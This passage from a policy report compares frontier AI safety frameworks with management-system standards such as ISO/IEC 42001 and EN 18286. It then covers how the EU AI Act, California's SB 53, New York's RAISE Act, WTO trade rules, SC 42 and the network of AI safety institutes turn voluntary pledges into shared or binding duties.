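A second developer might do the reverse. It runs every test, finds that its safeguards don't work and withholds the model, as promised. But it has no internal audit programme, no statement of applicability and no assessment of how its other products affect people. It has kept its pledge but would fail a certification audit. This combination is realistic, since many companies in the study by Stelling and colleagues scored zero on internal audit.

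The second developer protects the public better from biological weapons, at least for now. But if it later released a model with a working filter, an update could break the filter without anyone noticing.

### Capability against severity and likelihood

The two developers reached different answers partly because they measured different things. A capability threshold describes what a model can do, whereas safety standards such as ISO 14971 define risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. A model's capability is only one of many things that affect that probability.

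In some industries, the limits are expressed directly as risk. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, give two examples:

- In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours.
- In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

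Both limits come from regulators, not from ISO standards. The first is from the US Federal Aviation Administration and the second is from Britain's nuclear regulator. Frontier developers set their own limits and usually express them in words.

A simple formula shows what a capability test leaves out:

*expected deaths per year = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × deaths per success*

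Suppose that ten groups a year try to make a biological weapon, each has a one in 1,000 chance of success, and a success would kill 10,000 people. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year. If all ten groups get a model that triples their chances, the toll rises to 300, so the model adds 200. If safeguards keep the model away from nine of the groups, it adds only 20. (All these numbers are invented.)

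The model is equally capable in both cases, but the added risk differs by a factor of ten. A framework deals with this by requiring safeguards once a model crosses the threshold. But the firm can't use the threshold alone to decide whether 20 expected deaths a year is low enough. The threshold also doesn't account for changes in the outside world. If the number of groups doubled, the risk would double, but the model's test results would stay the same.

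#### Why do developers use capability anyway?

Developers can measure capability before release, which is a good reason to prefer it. Nobody knows how many groups would attempt an attack. If the number is anywhere from one to 100, the unprotected model could add between 20 and 2,000 deaths a year, and a firm eager to release would be tempted to use the low end. The firm would find it harder to dispute a test in which 45 percent of novices succeeded.

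Ziosi et al.'s *Open Problems* acknowledges that numerical estimates can hide uncertainty and look more precise than they are. For loss of control over an AI system, there are no relevant historical data to estimate from. Harms to human rights are also hard to express as a probability multiplied by a severity, and may not show up in capability tests.

Capability thresholds work reasonably well as a trigger for action, so it would be a mistake to replace them with risk estimates. But a risk estimate, even a rough one, is more useful for judging afterwards whether the safeguards are good enough.

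#### The problem of moving baselines

Many developers also judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds over a baseline. *Open Problems* reports that they use different baselines, including human performance, the world at an earlier date, the developer's previous model and competitors' models.

If the baseline moves with each release, small increases in risk accumulate. For example, if each new model raises the risk by 10 percent compared with the one before, the risk after five releases is 61 percent higher than at the start, although no single comparison looked alarming. Comparing a product with what already exists can be reasonable, and European transport regulation uses a similar principle for new systems. But safety-critical industries typically also judge the risk that remains after safeguards against a limit fixed in advance, which makes a gradual rise much easier to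 notice.

### How could the two be joined?

The easiest option needs no new standard. A developer could write its safety framework into its AI management system, with its capability thresholds among its risk criteria and its promise to stop as a condition of release. Auditors check a firm against its own rules as well as the standard, so releasing the model in the hypothetical case without safeguards would be a nonconformity that an outside auditor could find. The threshold could still be weak, and the firm could still rewrite its framework, but an outsider would have examined the firm's claim that it kept its promise.

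Ziosi and colleagues propose changes to future standards for frontier AI. Developers would have to justify their thresholds, connect each one to severity and likelihood, and make their levels comparable. They would also decide in advance how to respond to each result, and evaluate the risk again after adding safeguards. The standards would include practices from the frameworks, such as those on reporting incidents and when to bring in outside testers. These changes would be easier to agree on because a standards committee wouldn't have to choose one limit for everyone.

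Developers don't have to wait for those standards. Barrett et al. (2025) set out risk-management practices for general-purpose models, mainly for developers of the largest ones.

#### Safety margins

A developer can allow for imperfect tests by acting before a model reaches the threshold. In the invented case, the early test gave 35 percent and the fuller one 45, so the early test understated the danger by ten points. A ten-point margin would have required the firm to act at 30 percent, so the early test alone would have triggered the safeguards. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for such a margin, but *Open Problems* finds that company frameworks often lack one.

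This is probably the easiest of the proposals for a company to adopt. But some harmless models would get safeguards they don't need, which would make them more annoying for legitimate biologists to use.

#### Risk models

Researchers are also trying to connect test results with estimates of harm. *Open Problems* describes one method, in which they choose representative scenarios and divide each into steps. They estimate how each step would go without AI, use test results to estimate how much an AI model changes it, and combine the estimates into an overall figure. They have applied the method to nine models of cyber risk.

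Cyberattacks are a good place to start because they happen constantly and leave data behind. For biological weapons, the researchers would depend much more on expert judgement. Even so, a written model would show which assumption a firm had relied on, such as the number of groups in the formula above, so outsiders could challenge it more easily than a bare statement that the risk is "acceptable".

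#### What has to wait for research?

*Open Problems* sorts the unsolved questions by what stands in the way. Scientists don't yet agree on how to build risk models that cover enough of the ways things could go wrong. Defining acceptable risk in terms of actual harm conflicts with current practice, because the frameworks and established risk management start from different concepts. But the paper classes developers' inconsistent use of thresholds as a failure of implementation. If that is right, the leading firms could make their thresholds comparable without waiting for a scientific breakthrough, starting with a shared baseline for biological weapons.

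A standard also has to stay current. *Open Problems* notes that most existing standards for AI risk predate frontier AI, and new ISO standards are slow to write. One solution is to put lasting duties in the standard, such as justifying a threshold and retesting after adding safeguards, and the tests themselves in guidance that experts can update every few months. The standard could then require developers to follow the "state of the art".

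The EU's code already uses the phrase "state of the art", which has proved difficult to interpret. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), about a memo written with the Oxford group, points out that neither the code nor the law behind it settles what makes a practice state of the art, who should take part in deciding, or how to resolve competing claims. The memo proposes treating the state of the art as the product of a process involving a wide range of experts. An ISO standard that borrowed the phrase would need a similar process. Otherwise, each developer could declare its own practice state of the art, and the standard would again let the firm set its own limit.

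## How do laws turn pledges and standards into duties?

Laws give force to standards and pledges in two main ways. A legislature can give legal credit to firms that follow a recognised standard, which keeps the standard voluntary but gives firms a strong reason to follow it. It can also require firms to do something they had already promised. ISO/IEC 42001 has gained surprisingly little from the first approach. Company safety frameworks have gained more from the second, since California now requires the largest frontier developers to publish one, and most leading developers have agreed to give one to the EU's regulator.

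### How the EU AI Act uses standards

The EU regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Systems used for hiring, credit scoring and several other purposes count as high-risk. The companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name, called providers, must meet requirements on risk management, data, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

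The requirements are broad. Article 15, for instance, demands an "appropriate level of accuracy" without giving a figure. Standards are meant to supply the detail, in four steps:

1. The European Commission sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations.
2. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standard, and national standards bodies vote on it.
3. The Commission checks the result against the Act.
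4. If the two match, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard.

Under the EU AI Act, a provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity". The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which have to show that the system breaks the law. The presumption extends only to the requirements that the standard covers, and an annex to each standard maps its clauses to articles of the Act.

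Under the Act, the supplier that sold the screening tool to the hypothetical engineering firm is the provider of a high-risk system. If the supplier followed a harmonised standard on data quality, a regulator could still act against it for biased data, but would first need evidence that the data did not meet the Act's requirements.

Harmonised standards also affect who assesses some biometric systems, such as remote facial recognition. Under Article 43, a provider that applies the relevant standards in full may assess its own system. Otherwise it must use a notified body, a government-approved outside assessor. Hiring tools need no outside assessor either way, so the presumption of conformity mainly protects their suppliers against later challenges.

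### Why did the EU write its own management standard?

Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires every provider of a high-risk system to run a quality management system. Although the Commission generally prefers international standards, it decided that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001, the seemingly obvious choice, did not match those of the Act. It therefore asked for a new standard, which became EN 18286.

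In webinar slides, BSI (2026) described EN 18286 as "regulation-born" because its structure follows Article 17 rather than the usual pattern of management-system standards. BSI also listed requirements of Article 17 that older standards lack. The first is a strategy for complying with the law, including the conformity assessment, and BSI found nothing on this in ISO 9001 or ISO/IEC 42001. Article 17 also requires procedures for monitoring a product after sale, reporting serious incidents and communicating with the authorities.

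| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended user | Any organisation that provides or uses AI | Providers of AI systems, above all high-risk ones |
| Purpose | To manage AI in line with the organisation's own objectives | To meet Article 17 of the AI Act |
| Systems covered | Those the organisation puts in scope | For legal purposes, every high-risk system the provider sells in the EU |
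| Who judges whether a risk is acceptable | The organisation | The provider first, but a regulator can overrule it |
| Legal effect in the EU | None of its own | Presumption of conformity |

The fourth row matters most for safety. The Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, and addresses harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. Under Article 9, the risk that remains after safeguards must be acceptable. The Act sets no numerical limit, so the provider still makes the first judgement, much as it would under ISO/IEC 42001. But under the Act, a regulator can reject that judgement and fine the provider. A provider that raised its limit from 12 to 16 just to release a product would have to defend the higher figure to the regulator.

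#### When did EN 18286 take effect?

National bodies finished voting on EN 18286 on 11 June 2026, according to CEN's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026). In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication and called it the first harmonised standard for the Act. That description was slightly premature, because the Commission had not yet cited the standard. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates the standard's legal effect to 14 October 2026, after the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal.

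EN 18286 covers only one of the ten areas in which the Commission asked for standards. A provider that follows it can show that it has a good management system, but gets no presumption that its data are sound, its AI system is accurate or its human oversight works.

The legal basis for the presumption also has a small gap. The European Commission's request to the standards bodies describes Article 40 of the Act as giving a presumption for Articles 9 to 15, but the duty to have a quality management system is in Article 17. A sentence that lawmakers added to Article 40 in 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), refers to a presumption covering the section that contains Article 17, so lawmakers evidently assume that the presumption extends that far. The gap probably matters more to lawyers than to providers, since a regulator would in any case find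 it awkward to punish a provider for following a standard that the Commission had checked and cited for this purpose.

#### Is ISO/IEC 42001 still useful in Europe?

ISO/IEC 42001 became a European standard in March 2026, and CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) lists JTC 21, the same committee that wrote EN 18286, as responsible for it. This could easily mislead a buyer, because "EN" means only that European standards bodies have adopted the text. A supplier that advertises conformity with EN ISO/IEC 42001 is following a European standard but not a harmonised one, so it gets no presumption of conformity.

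The work is still useful, though, because both standards require assigned roles, records and risk processes. Dhiman recommends keeping one set of controls and evidence for both, but accepts that a voluntary certificate cannot substitute for legal conformity.

International work enters the European standards in other ways. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, gives the example of logging. ISO and IEC were finishing an international standard on how AI systems keep logs while JTC 21 worked on a European one for the logging duty in Article 12. Smith describes a division of labour in which the technical foundations come from the international level. This seems a more promising model for convergence than EN 18286, because the European committee builds on the international text instead of replacing it.

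### What did the Digital Omnibus change?

The European Union's high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but most of the standards weren't ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

| High-risk systems | Old date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
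| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

Lawmakers cited the late standards among the main reasons for the new dates, along with governments' delay in appointing the authorities that will enforce the rules. The Commission had originally wanted the rules to start only once standards were available. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the final text dropped that link, so the new dates apply whether or not the standards exist.

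Fixed dates are probably better, because company employees draft much of the standards, and under the Commission's plan a slow committee could have delayed the law. But providers may now have a legal duty in December 2027 without a harmonised standard that explains how to meet it.

Some products will be exempt for longer than the postponed dates suggest. A system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. The Omnibus clarifies that selling a single unit before the deadline is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. If the supplier of the screening tool sold its first copy in November 2027, it could keep selling that version to private employers for years. Suppliers update most AI products often, so many of these exemptions may not last, but suppliers would have a reason to avoid significant design changes. Providers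 and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

#### Speed and openness

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced "exceptional" measures to make the key standards available by the end of 2026, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. That target was always going to be difficult to meet, because the European standard on logging had only reached public comment and a first national vote in June.

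A small group works faster, but fewer people can see or influence what it does. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission how it reviews AI standards, how transparent the process is and who takes part. In late November 2026 she asked the Commission to ensure more transparency from the standards organisations (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her concern is understandable, because people expect to be able to find out who wrote their laws, and a standard that shifts the burden of proof in a discrimination case functions partly as a law.

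### Legal credit in American states

Some American states have given firms legal credit for following a standard or framework. Colorado went furthest with its AI Act of 2024, which gave firms accused of breaking the law an affirmative defence. A firm could escape liability by proving that it had found and fixed the violation itself and was otherwise following a recognised framework, and the act named both NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001. But as Dhiman notes, Colorado repealed and replaced the law in 2026. The original act's high-risk duties had not yet started to apply, so the defence was never used.

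Two laws from 2025 are weaker versions of the same idea:

- **Texas** protects a firm that discovers its own violation through an internal review, if it substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another nationally or internationally recognised framework. ISO/IEC 42001 would probably qualify, but the statute doesn't name it.
- **Montana** requires those who run critical infrastructure with AI to have a risk policy that considers NIST's framework, ISO's AI management standard or a similar text. A firm can consider a standard and then ignore most of it.

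Giving legal credit for following a process standard is risky when the standard lets firms choose their own limits. A firm could set a lax limit, follow its procedures and then cite them in its defense if sued. Colorado reduced this risk by also requiring the firm to have fixed the violation. A legislature could reduce it further by giving credit only for standards that define unacceptable harm, which would exclude ISO/IEC 42001.

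### National adoption in China and India

China and India have adopted ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged as a national standard. China published its version, GB/T 45081, in 2024. The "T" means the standard is recommended, so Chinese firms may choose whether to follow it.

European countries have done the same, since CEN's members must adopt European standards as national ones. The Dutch edition, from NEN (2026), is listed as identical to the 2023 text. Organisations in Shenzhen, Pune and Rotterdam can therefore work from the same clauses and 38 controls.

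Countries that adopt the same management-system standard agree on its requirements, and this agreement is wider than any the summits have achieved on safety. But adoption alone creates no legal duty, and each organisation still decides how much risk to accept. Adoption does give officials a national document to cite in a tender or regulation, often in their own language, and makes it easier for national accreditation bodies to supervise certifiers. In China, separate binding rules require providers of generative AI services to the public to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms if the services could influence opinion. A certificate for GB/T 45081, China's version of the standard, doesn't exempt them.

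### The WTO rule on international standards

Trade law gives governments a further reason to use international standards. Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to use relevant international standards "as a basis for" their technical regulations, unless the standard would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as protecting health. Under Article 2.5, a regulation that pursues such an aim and follows the international standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

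In the best-known case, Peru challenged an EU regulation that reserved the name "sardines" for one European species. An international food standard allowed sellers to use the name for other species if they added a qualifier, such as the place of origin. Peru won in 2002. The WTO's Appellate Body found that a regulation that contradicts a standard is not based on it. It also ruled that the complaining country must prove that the standard would have been effective and appropriate.

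A government might try the same argument about AI and complain that the EU had bypassed ISO/IEC 42001. It would face several difficulties:

- **Goods and services.** The agreement covers goods. A medical scanner with built-in AI is a good, but a chatbot that runs on a server abroad looks much more like a service. WTO members have never fully settled how to classify software delivered online.
- **Products and organisations.** A technical regulation lays down product characteristics or related production methods. A rule about audits and management reviews may not fit that definition.
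- **Voluntary standards.** The AI Act does not oblige anyone to use EN 18286. A separate code asks standards bodies to build on international standards, but it contains a similar exception.
- **The exception itself.** The Commission's stated reason for rejecting ISO/IEC 42001, that its goals and definitions don't match the Act, is a ready-made argument that the standard was inappropriate.

The WTO's agreement on services is weaker. Members must take account of international standards when judging whether a country's technical standards or licensing rules for services undermine its trade commitments, but they don't have to base their own rules on those standards. Enforcement is also uncertain. The Appellate Body has not had enough members to hear cases since 2019, so a country that loses can block the ruling by appealing.

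For most frontier AI, the WTO rule is better seen as a reason to join standards committees early than as something a court is likely to enforce. It has the most influence on physical products, because customs officials can stop a shipment.

### The EU's code for general-purpose AI

Frontier models as such come under a separate part of the AI Act, not the high-risk standards. That part has applied since August 2025. Article 55 requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

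Safety frameworks are covered in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, and not in Article 55 itself. A developer that signs the code's chapter on safety and security agrees to write a framework, keep it up to date and follow it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show the Commission in some other way that it complies with Article 55.

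Much of the safety chapter will look familiar to anyone who has read a company framework. Signatories set tiers of capability, test models against them, add safeguards and protect the model's weights. They go ahead only if they find the remaining risk acceptable. The code adds several things that the companies had mostly left open:

- **A minimum list of dangers.** All signatories must consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework three months before the code appeared.
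- **Measurable tiers.** A tier described only as "severe" would not be enough.
- **Outside evaluators.** Signatories use them unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they can't find a qualified evaluator.
- **Reports to a regulator.** The Commission's AI Office receives the framework and a report on each model.

The code also covers management, the area in which the company frameworks scored worst against the practices of other industries. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines this part. Signatories must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. They must give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and describe the allocation in the framework. These requirements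 are a more detailed version of the promise on roles and resources that firms made in Seoul. ISO/IEC 42001's requirements for leadership and internal audit serve much the same purpose.

#### How binding is the code?

Signing a code of practice is voluntary and brings less legal benefit than following a harmonised standard. According to the Omnibus, codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. Providers may still rely on a code that the Commission has found adequate. In practice, a signatory can expect the AI Office to check whether it follows the code, while a developer that hasn't signed has to explain its whole approach.

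The duties behind the code are binding, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities have begun enforcement. Fines for model providers can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act can also turn a promise into a duty more directly. If the Commission is concerned about a model and the developer offers measures to address the concern, Article 93 lets the Commission make that offer legally binding. The Omnibus created a similar power for AI systems under the AI Office's supervision, such as a chatbot built on its developer's own model. A company that breaks a binding commitment about such a system faces a fine, and may have to pay up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day until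 it complies. Binding commitments are much stronger than summit pledges, but the Commission can use this power only after a regulator has identified a concern.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It requires a "large frontier developer" to write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

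The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including setting thresholds for catastrophic risk, applying safeguards, using outside assessors, protecting unreleased model weights, and managing the risks of models that the developer uses only internally. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades control by its developer or user.

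The first of the ten subjects is how the developer incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". This is the closest link between frontier frameworks and standards in any of these laws, but it is loose because the law names no standard and sets no minimum. A developer could satisfy the requirement by explaining that it holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its products and uses NIST's framework when assessing risks, or perhaps by explaining that it finds existing standards of little use for frontier models.

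Most of the law's force comes from two other provisions. A developer must comply with the framework it publishes, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer sets a threshold in its framework and promises to withhold any model that crosses it, releasing such a model violates state law.

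This arrangement has the same weakness as certification, because a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. This is a sensible way to avoid legal trouble over a policy that goes further than the law, but it means readers have to check which of a company's promises the attorney general can enforce.

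SB 53 also lets California's emergency services office accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document as equivalent to the state's incident-reporting rules. A developer that followed the federal version would then not have to report the same incident under both.

#### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to California's law. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and, like California's law, will require large developers to publish frameworks. It is stricter on some points. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California for incidents that pose no imminent danger to life. Fines for repeat violations can reach $3 million, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers.

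The two laws overlap enough that one framework could probably satisfy both. Their future depends partly on the federal government. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could override them.

### From the Seoul pledge to law

In Seoul in May 2024, 16 firms promised to publish safety frameworks. Less than two years later, California had written a version of that promise into law, and the EU had included one in its code of practice.

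| | Seoul commitments | EU code, under Article 55 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have a framework? | Firms that signed | Signatories with a systemic-risk model | Developers above the computing and revenue limits |
| Which dangers? | "Severe risks", which the firm identifies | Four named risks, plus others the firm finds | Catastrophic risks, as the statute defines them |
| Who sets the thresholds? | The firm | The firm, but they must be measurable | The firm |
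| Must it stop at a threshold? | Yes, if it can't keep the risk below it | Yes, if the risk is not acceptable | Only if its framework says so |
| Who can read the framework? | The public, with some exceptions | The AI Office; the public may get a summary | The public, with some redactions |
| What if the firm changes it? | It explains the change publicly | It tells the AI Office | It publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days, if the change is material |
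| What if the firm breaks it? | Bad publicity | A fine, if it has also broken Article 55 | Up to $1 million per violation |

The largest change is that public authorities can now check compliance. The Seoul commitments gave nobody the authority to interpret them, whereas the AI Office can demand documents and the Californian attorney general can go to court. For a developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum European fine would be about $300 million, compared with at most $1 million per violation in California. A large developer could treat the Californian fine as a minor expense, but it would probably take the publicity of being sued over safety more seriously.

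The EU kept more of the promise to stop than California did. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model, but the developer may describe a process that never blocks a release. California is stronger on publication. Signatories to the European code publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so Europeans may learn more about a model's safety from a document written to comply with California law than from the one their regulator receives.

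The two sets of rules also reach different companies. According to METR's list, Mistral AI had not published a framework under the Seoul commitments. Its revenue has probably been too low for SB 53 to require one, but as a signatory of the European code, it has to write one for any model with systemic risk. Zhipu AI also signed in Seoul without publishing a framework. It has not signed the European code and is unlikely to meet the Californian revenue limit soon, but it would still have to comply with Article 55 if it offered a sufficiently powerful model in the EU.

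Neither SB 53 nor the code contains a real equivalent of the firms' promise in the Seoul text to align their thresholds with international agreements. If OpenAI and Google chose very different limits for biological weapons, California could require each to keep to its own limit, but SB 53 gives the attorney general no basis for asking the company with the looser limit to adopt the stricter one.

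## Who is trying to build shared standards, and where do they disagree?

California and the EU can hold a developer to the limits it sets for itself, but neither can make two developers adopt the same limit. A shared limit, or even a shared way to measure how close a model is to reaching it, would have to come from bodies that work across borders. Those trying include the international standards organisations, a network of government testing institutes, the G7 together with the leading AI firms, and rival groupings led by China and the United States. Most of them want tests of advanced AI to be comparable, but they disagree about who should write the standards and which countries to leave out.

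### ISO, IEC and ITU

On 2 December 2025, ISO, IEC and ITU issued the Seoul Statement at a summit on AI standards in South Korea. (It is separate from the Seoul Declaration that governments signed in May 2024.) ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026) reproduces the text, in which the three organisations commit to:

1. incorporate "socio-technical dimensions" in standards, meaning how AI interacts with people, organisations and society
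2. deepen their understanding of how standards and human rights affect each other
3. strengthen an inclusive community of people who develop and apply AI standards
4. enhance cooperation between governments and companies on building skills and capacity

None of the four commitments has a deadline, and the organisations did not name a standard they would write or change. Holding a seminar would be enough to meet the second. The first is more promising, because a committee can act on it in every new project. For example, a standard for testing hiring tools could cover what recruiters do with the scores as well as how accurate the scores are. The text does not mention frontier AI or severe risks.

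The organisers expected more than 300 participants from 65 countries at the summit, according to ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025), issued on the opening day. ITU later counted about 270 from 49.

The three organisations also share a catalogue, ITU's *AI Standards Exchange Database*, which lists more than 870 AI standards and related documents, some still in preparation. It sorts them by industry and by the human activity that the AI automates. According to ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*, the organisations proposed the database in October 2024 in response to the Global Digital Compact. It is one of the few practical results of the General Assembly's requests to standards bodies.

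The database helps a small firm find out which documents exist, but it holds only links, and ITU notes that some lead to a page where the user has to buy the document. The database also doesn't resolve conflicts between the documents it lists, and there are probably quite a few conflicts in a field with 870 documents.

### What is SC 42 working on?

SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee that wrote ISO/IEC 42001, had 40 published documents and 61 active projects in September 2025, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). It had added 17 of those projects in the previous year. Many of the newer projects concern generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), a category that includes most frontier models.

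| Subject | What SC 42 is doing or planning |
|---|---|
| Testing generative AI | Considering a proposal from Singapore, ISO/IEC 42119-8 |
| Risks of generative AI | Writing guidance, ISO/IEC TS 25568 |
| AI incidents | Working on how to report them |
| Conformity assessment | Writing a general framework for schemes that assess AI systems |
| AI agents | Planning work on the data that agents use as context, and later on how people and agents work together |
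| Artificial general intelligence | Listing it as a "potential" topic, five or more years away |

The Singaporean proposal may be the most important for safety. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) describes it as the first international standard of its kind for generative AI. It covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. At present, one company can red-team a chatbot for an afternoon and another for three weeks, and both can truthfully tell customers that they red-teamed it. A separate test standard can fix this, but ISO/IEC 42001 can't, because the ISO/IEC Directives keep test methods out of management-system standards.

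The guidance on generative AI is less ambitious. The scope given in Genorma's *ISO/IEC NP TS 25568* covers the sources of risk, the people who face it, and advice on analysing and treating it. Like ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance will set no requirements.

None of SC 42's listed projects specifically addresses dangerous capabilities, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon. Standards work on these has started at the national level. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited experts in June to help write a framework for the most advanced general-purpose systems, and mentioned cyber and biological threats. The American committee in charge, INCITS, also organises US participation in JTC 1, so the finished framework could become an American proposal to SC 42. Other countries would then be commenting on an American draft, a much weaker position than writing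 the first draft themselves.

### Who takes part in SC 42?

In September 2025, ISO's AI committee, SC 42, had 75 national bodies as members, 49 participating and 26 observing. That was over 15 percent more than a year earlier, but more than half of ISO's 170 members still did not belong to the committee. About a third of SC 42's members come from developing countries.

The membership count also overstates how many national bodies attend meetings. Enterprise Singapore expected more than 35 at the committee's April 2026 meeting, about half of the total. Indiplomacy (2026) lists the United States, China, Japan, Germany, France, South Korea and Britain among them. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) names the American, Chinese and Russian bodies as participating members at a May meeting of SC 42's parent committee. Standards experts from these countries evidently still work together, even though their governments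 voted against each other on AI at the UN.

The business plan also names the people who run the committee and its working groups. They hold 19 posts between them:

| Country | Posts |
|---|---|
| United States | 4, including the chair and the committee manager |
| Ireland | 4 |
| Japan | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 2 |
| Australia, China, France, Italy, South Africa, Switzerland | 1 each |

Ireland has as many posts as the United States, so a small country can gain influence by supplying people willing to do the work. But participants have to be able to afford it, and South Africa is the only African country on the list.

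Some of the organisations that know most about frontier models have no formal place in SC 42. ISO's list of the committee's liaison organisations includes Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and MLCommons, which makes AI benchmarks. It does not include the Frontier Model Forum, to which the largest American developers belong, or the international network of safety institutes. Their staff can join as individual experts through a national body, but neither organisation can comment on a draft in its own name. The committee therefore learns what they know about testing frontier models only if a participant passes it on.

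### The network of safety institutes

After the Bletchley summit, several governments set up institutes to test advanced AI. In November 2024, nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), which they said built on the Seoul Statement of Intent. The countries are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

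In December 2025, the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and announces that Britain will coordinate the group. The new name drops the word "safety", as the summit declarations did, although "measurement" arguably describes the institutes' joint work more accurately.

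They began their joint work at the launch with a trial testing exercise on Meta's Llama 3.1 model, and found that small differences in method could change the results. Two more exercises in 2025 covered tests in several languages and tests of AI agents.

The choice of test method can greatly change the reported result. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of completing a hacking task each time it tries. One institute gives it a single attempt at each of many such tasks and reports a success rate of 20 percent. Another gives the same model ten attempts at each task and counts the task as completed if any attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, it reports about 89 percent. Both figures are correct, but a government that compared them might conclude that the second institute had tested a different model, four times as dangerous as the first.

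The network's first guide to best practice addresses this problem. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, explains that the guide is mainly for outside evaluators. It covers how to:

- define what a test is for and choose suitable benchmarks
- keep results comparable, both in how the model produces its answers and in how evaluators score them
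- bring out a model's full capabilities
- keep logs and find errors in the test itself

The members plan to work on agents next. The guide is voluntary, but it could be useful soon, since six American companies have promised to engage outside auditors by the end of December 2026 without choosing a standard for the audits. The companies could agree that any tests of their models will follow the guide.

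The Canadian institute argued that evaluators should be open about their purpose and methods but hold back sensitive details, such as test questions about weapons. Published questions could help an attacker, and they could also end up in a model's training data, after which a high score would mean little. Anyone can buy an international standard, so one that covers dangerous capabilities can describe how to build a good biology test but shouldn't include the test itself.

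#### Three ways to choose the members

Before the network existed, Kristina Fort's *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards for Frontier AI Safety* (2024) proposed that the institutes help write international standards. She considered three possible memberships: the countries that signed the Seoul Declaration, those countries plus China, and every country. She thought the three could run in parallel, with the institutes keeping them consistent.

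The first model has more or less come true, since all ten of the network's members except Kenya signed the Seoul Declaration. The second has not, because China is still outside the network. The closest thing to the third is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to all member states but does not write standards.

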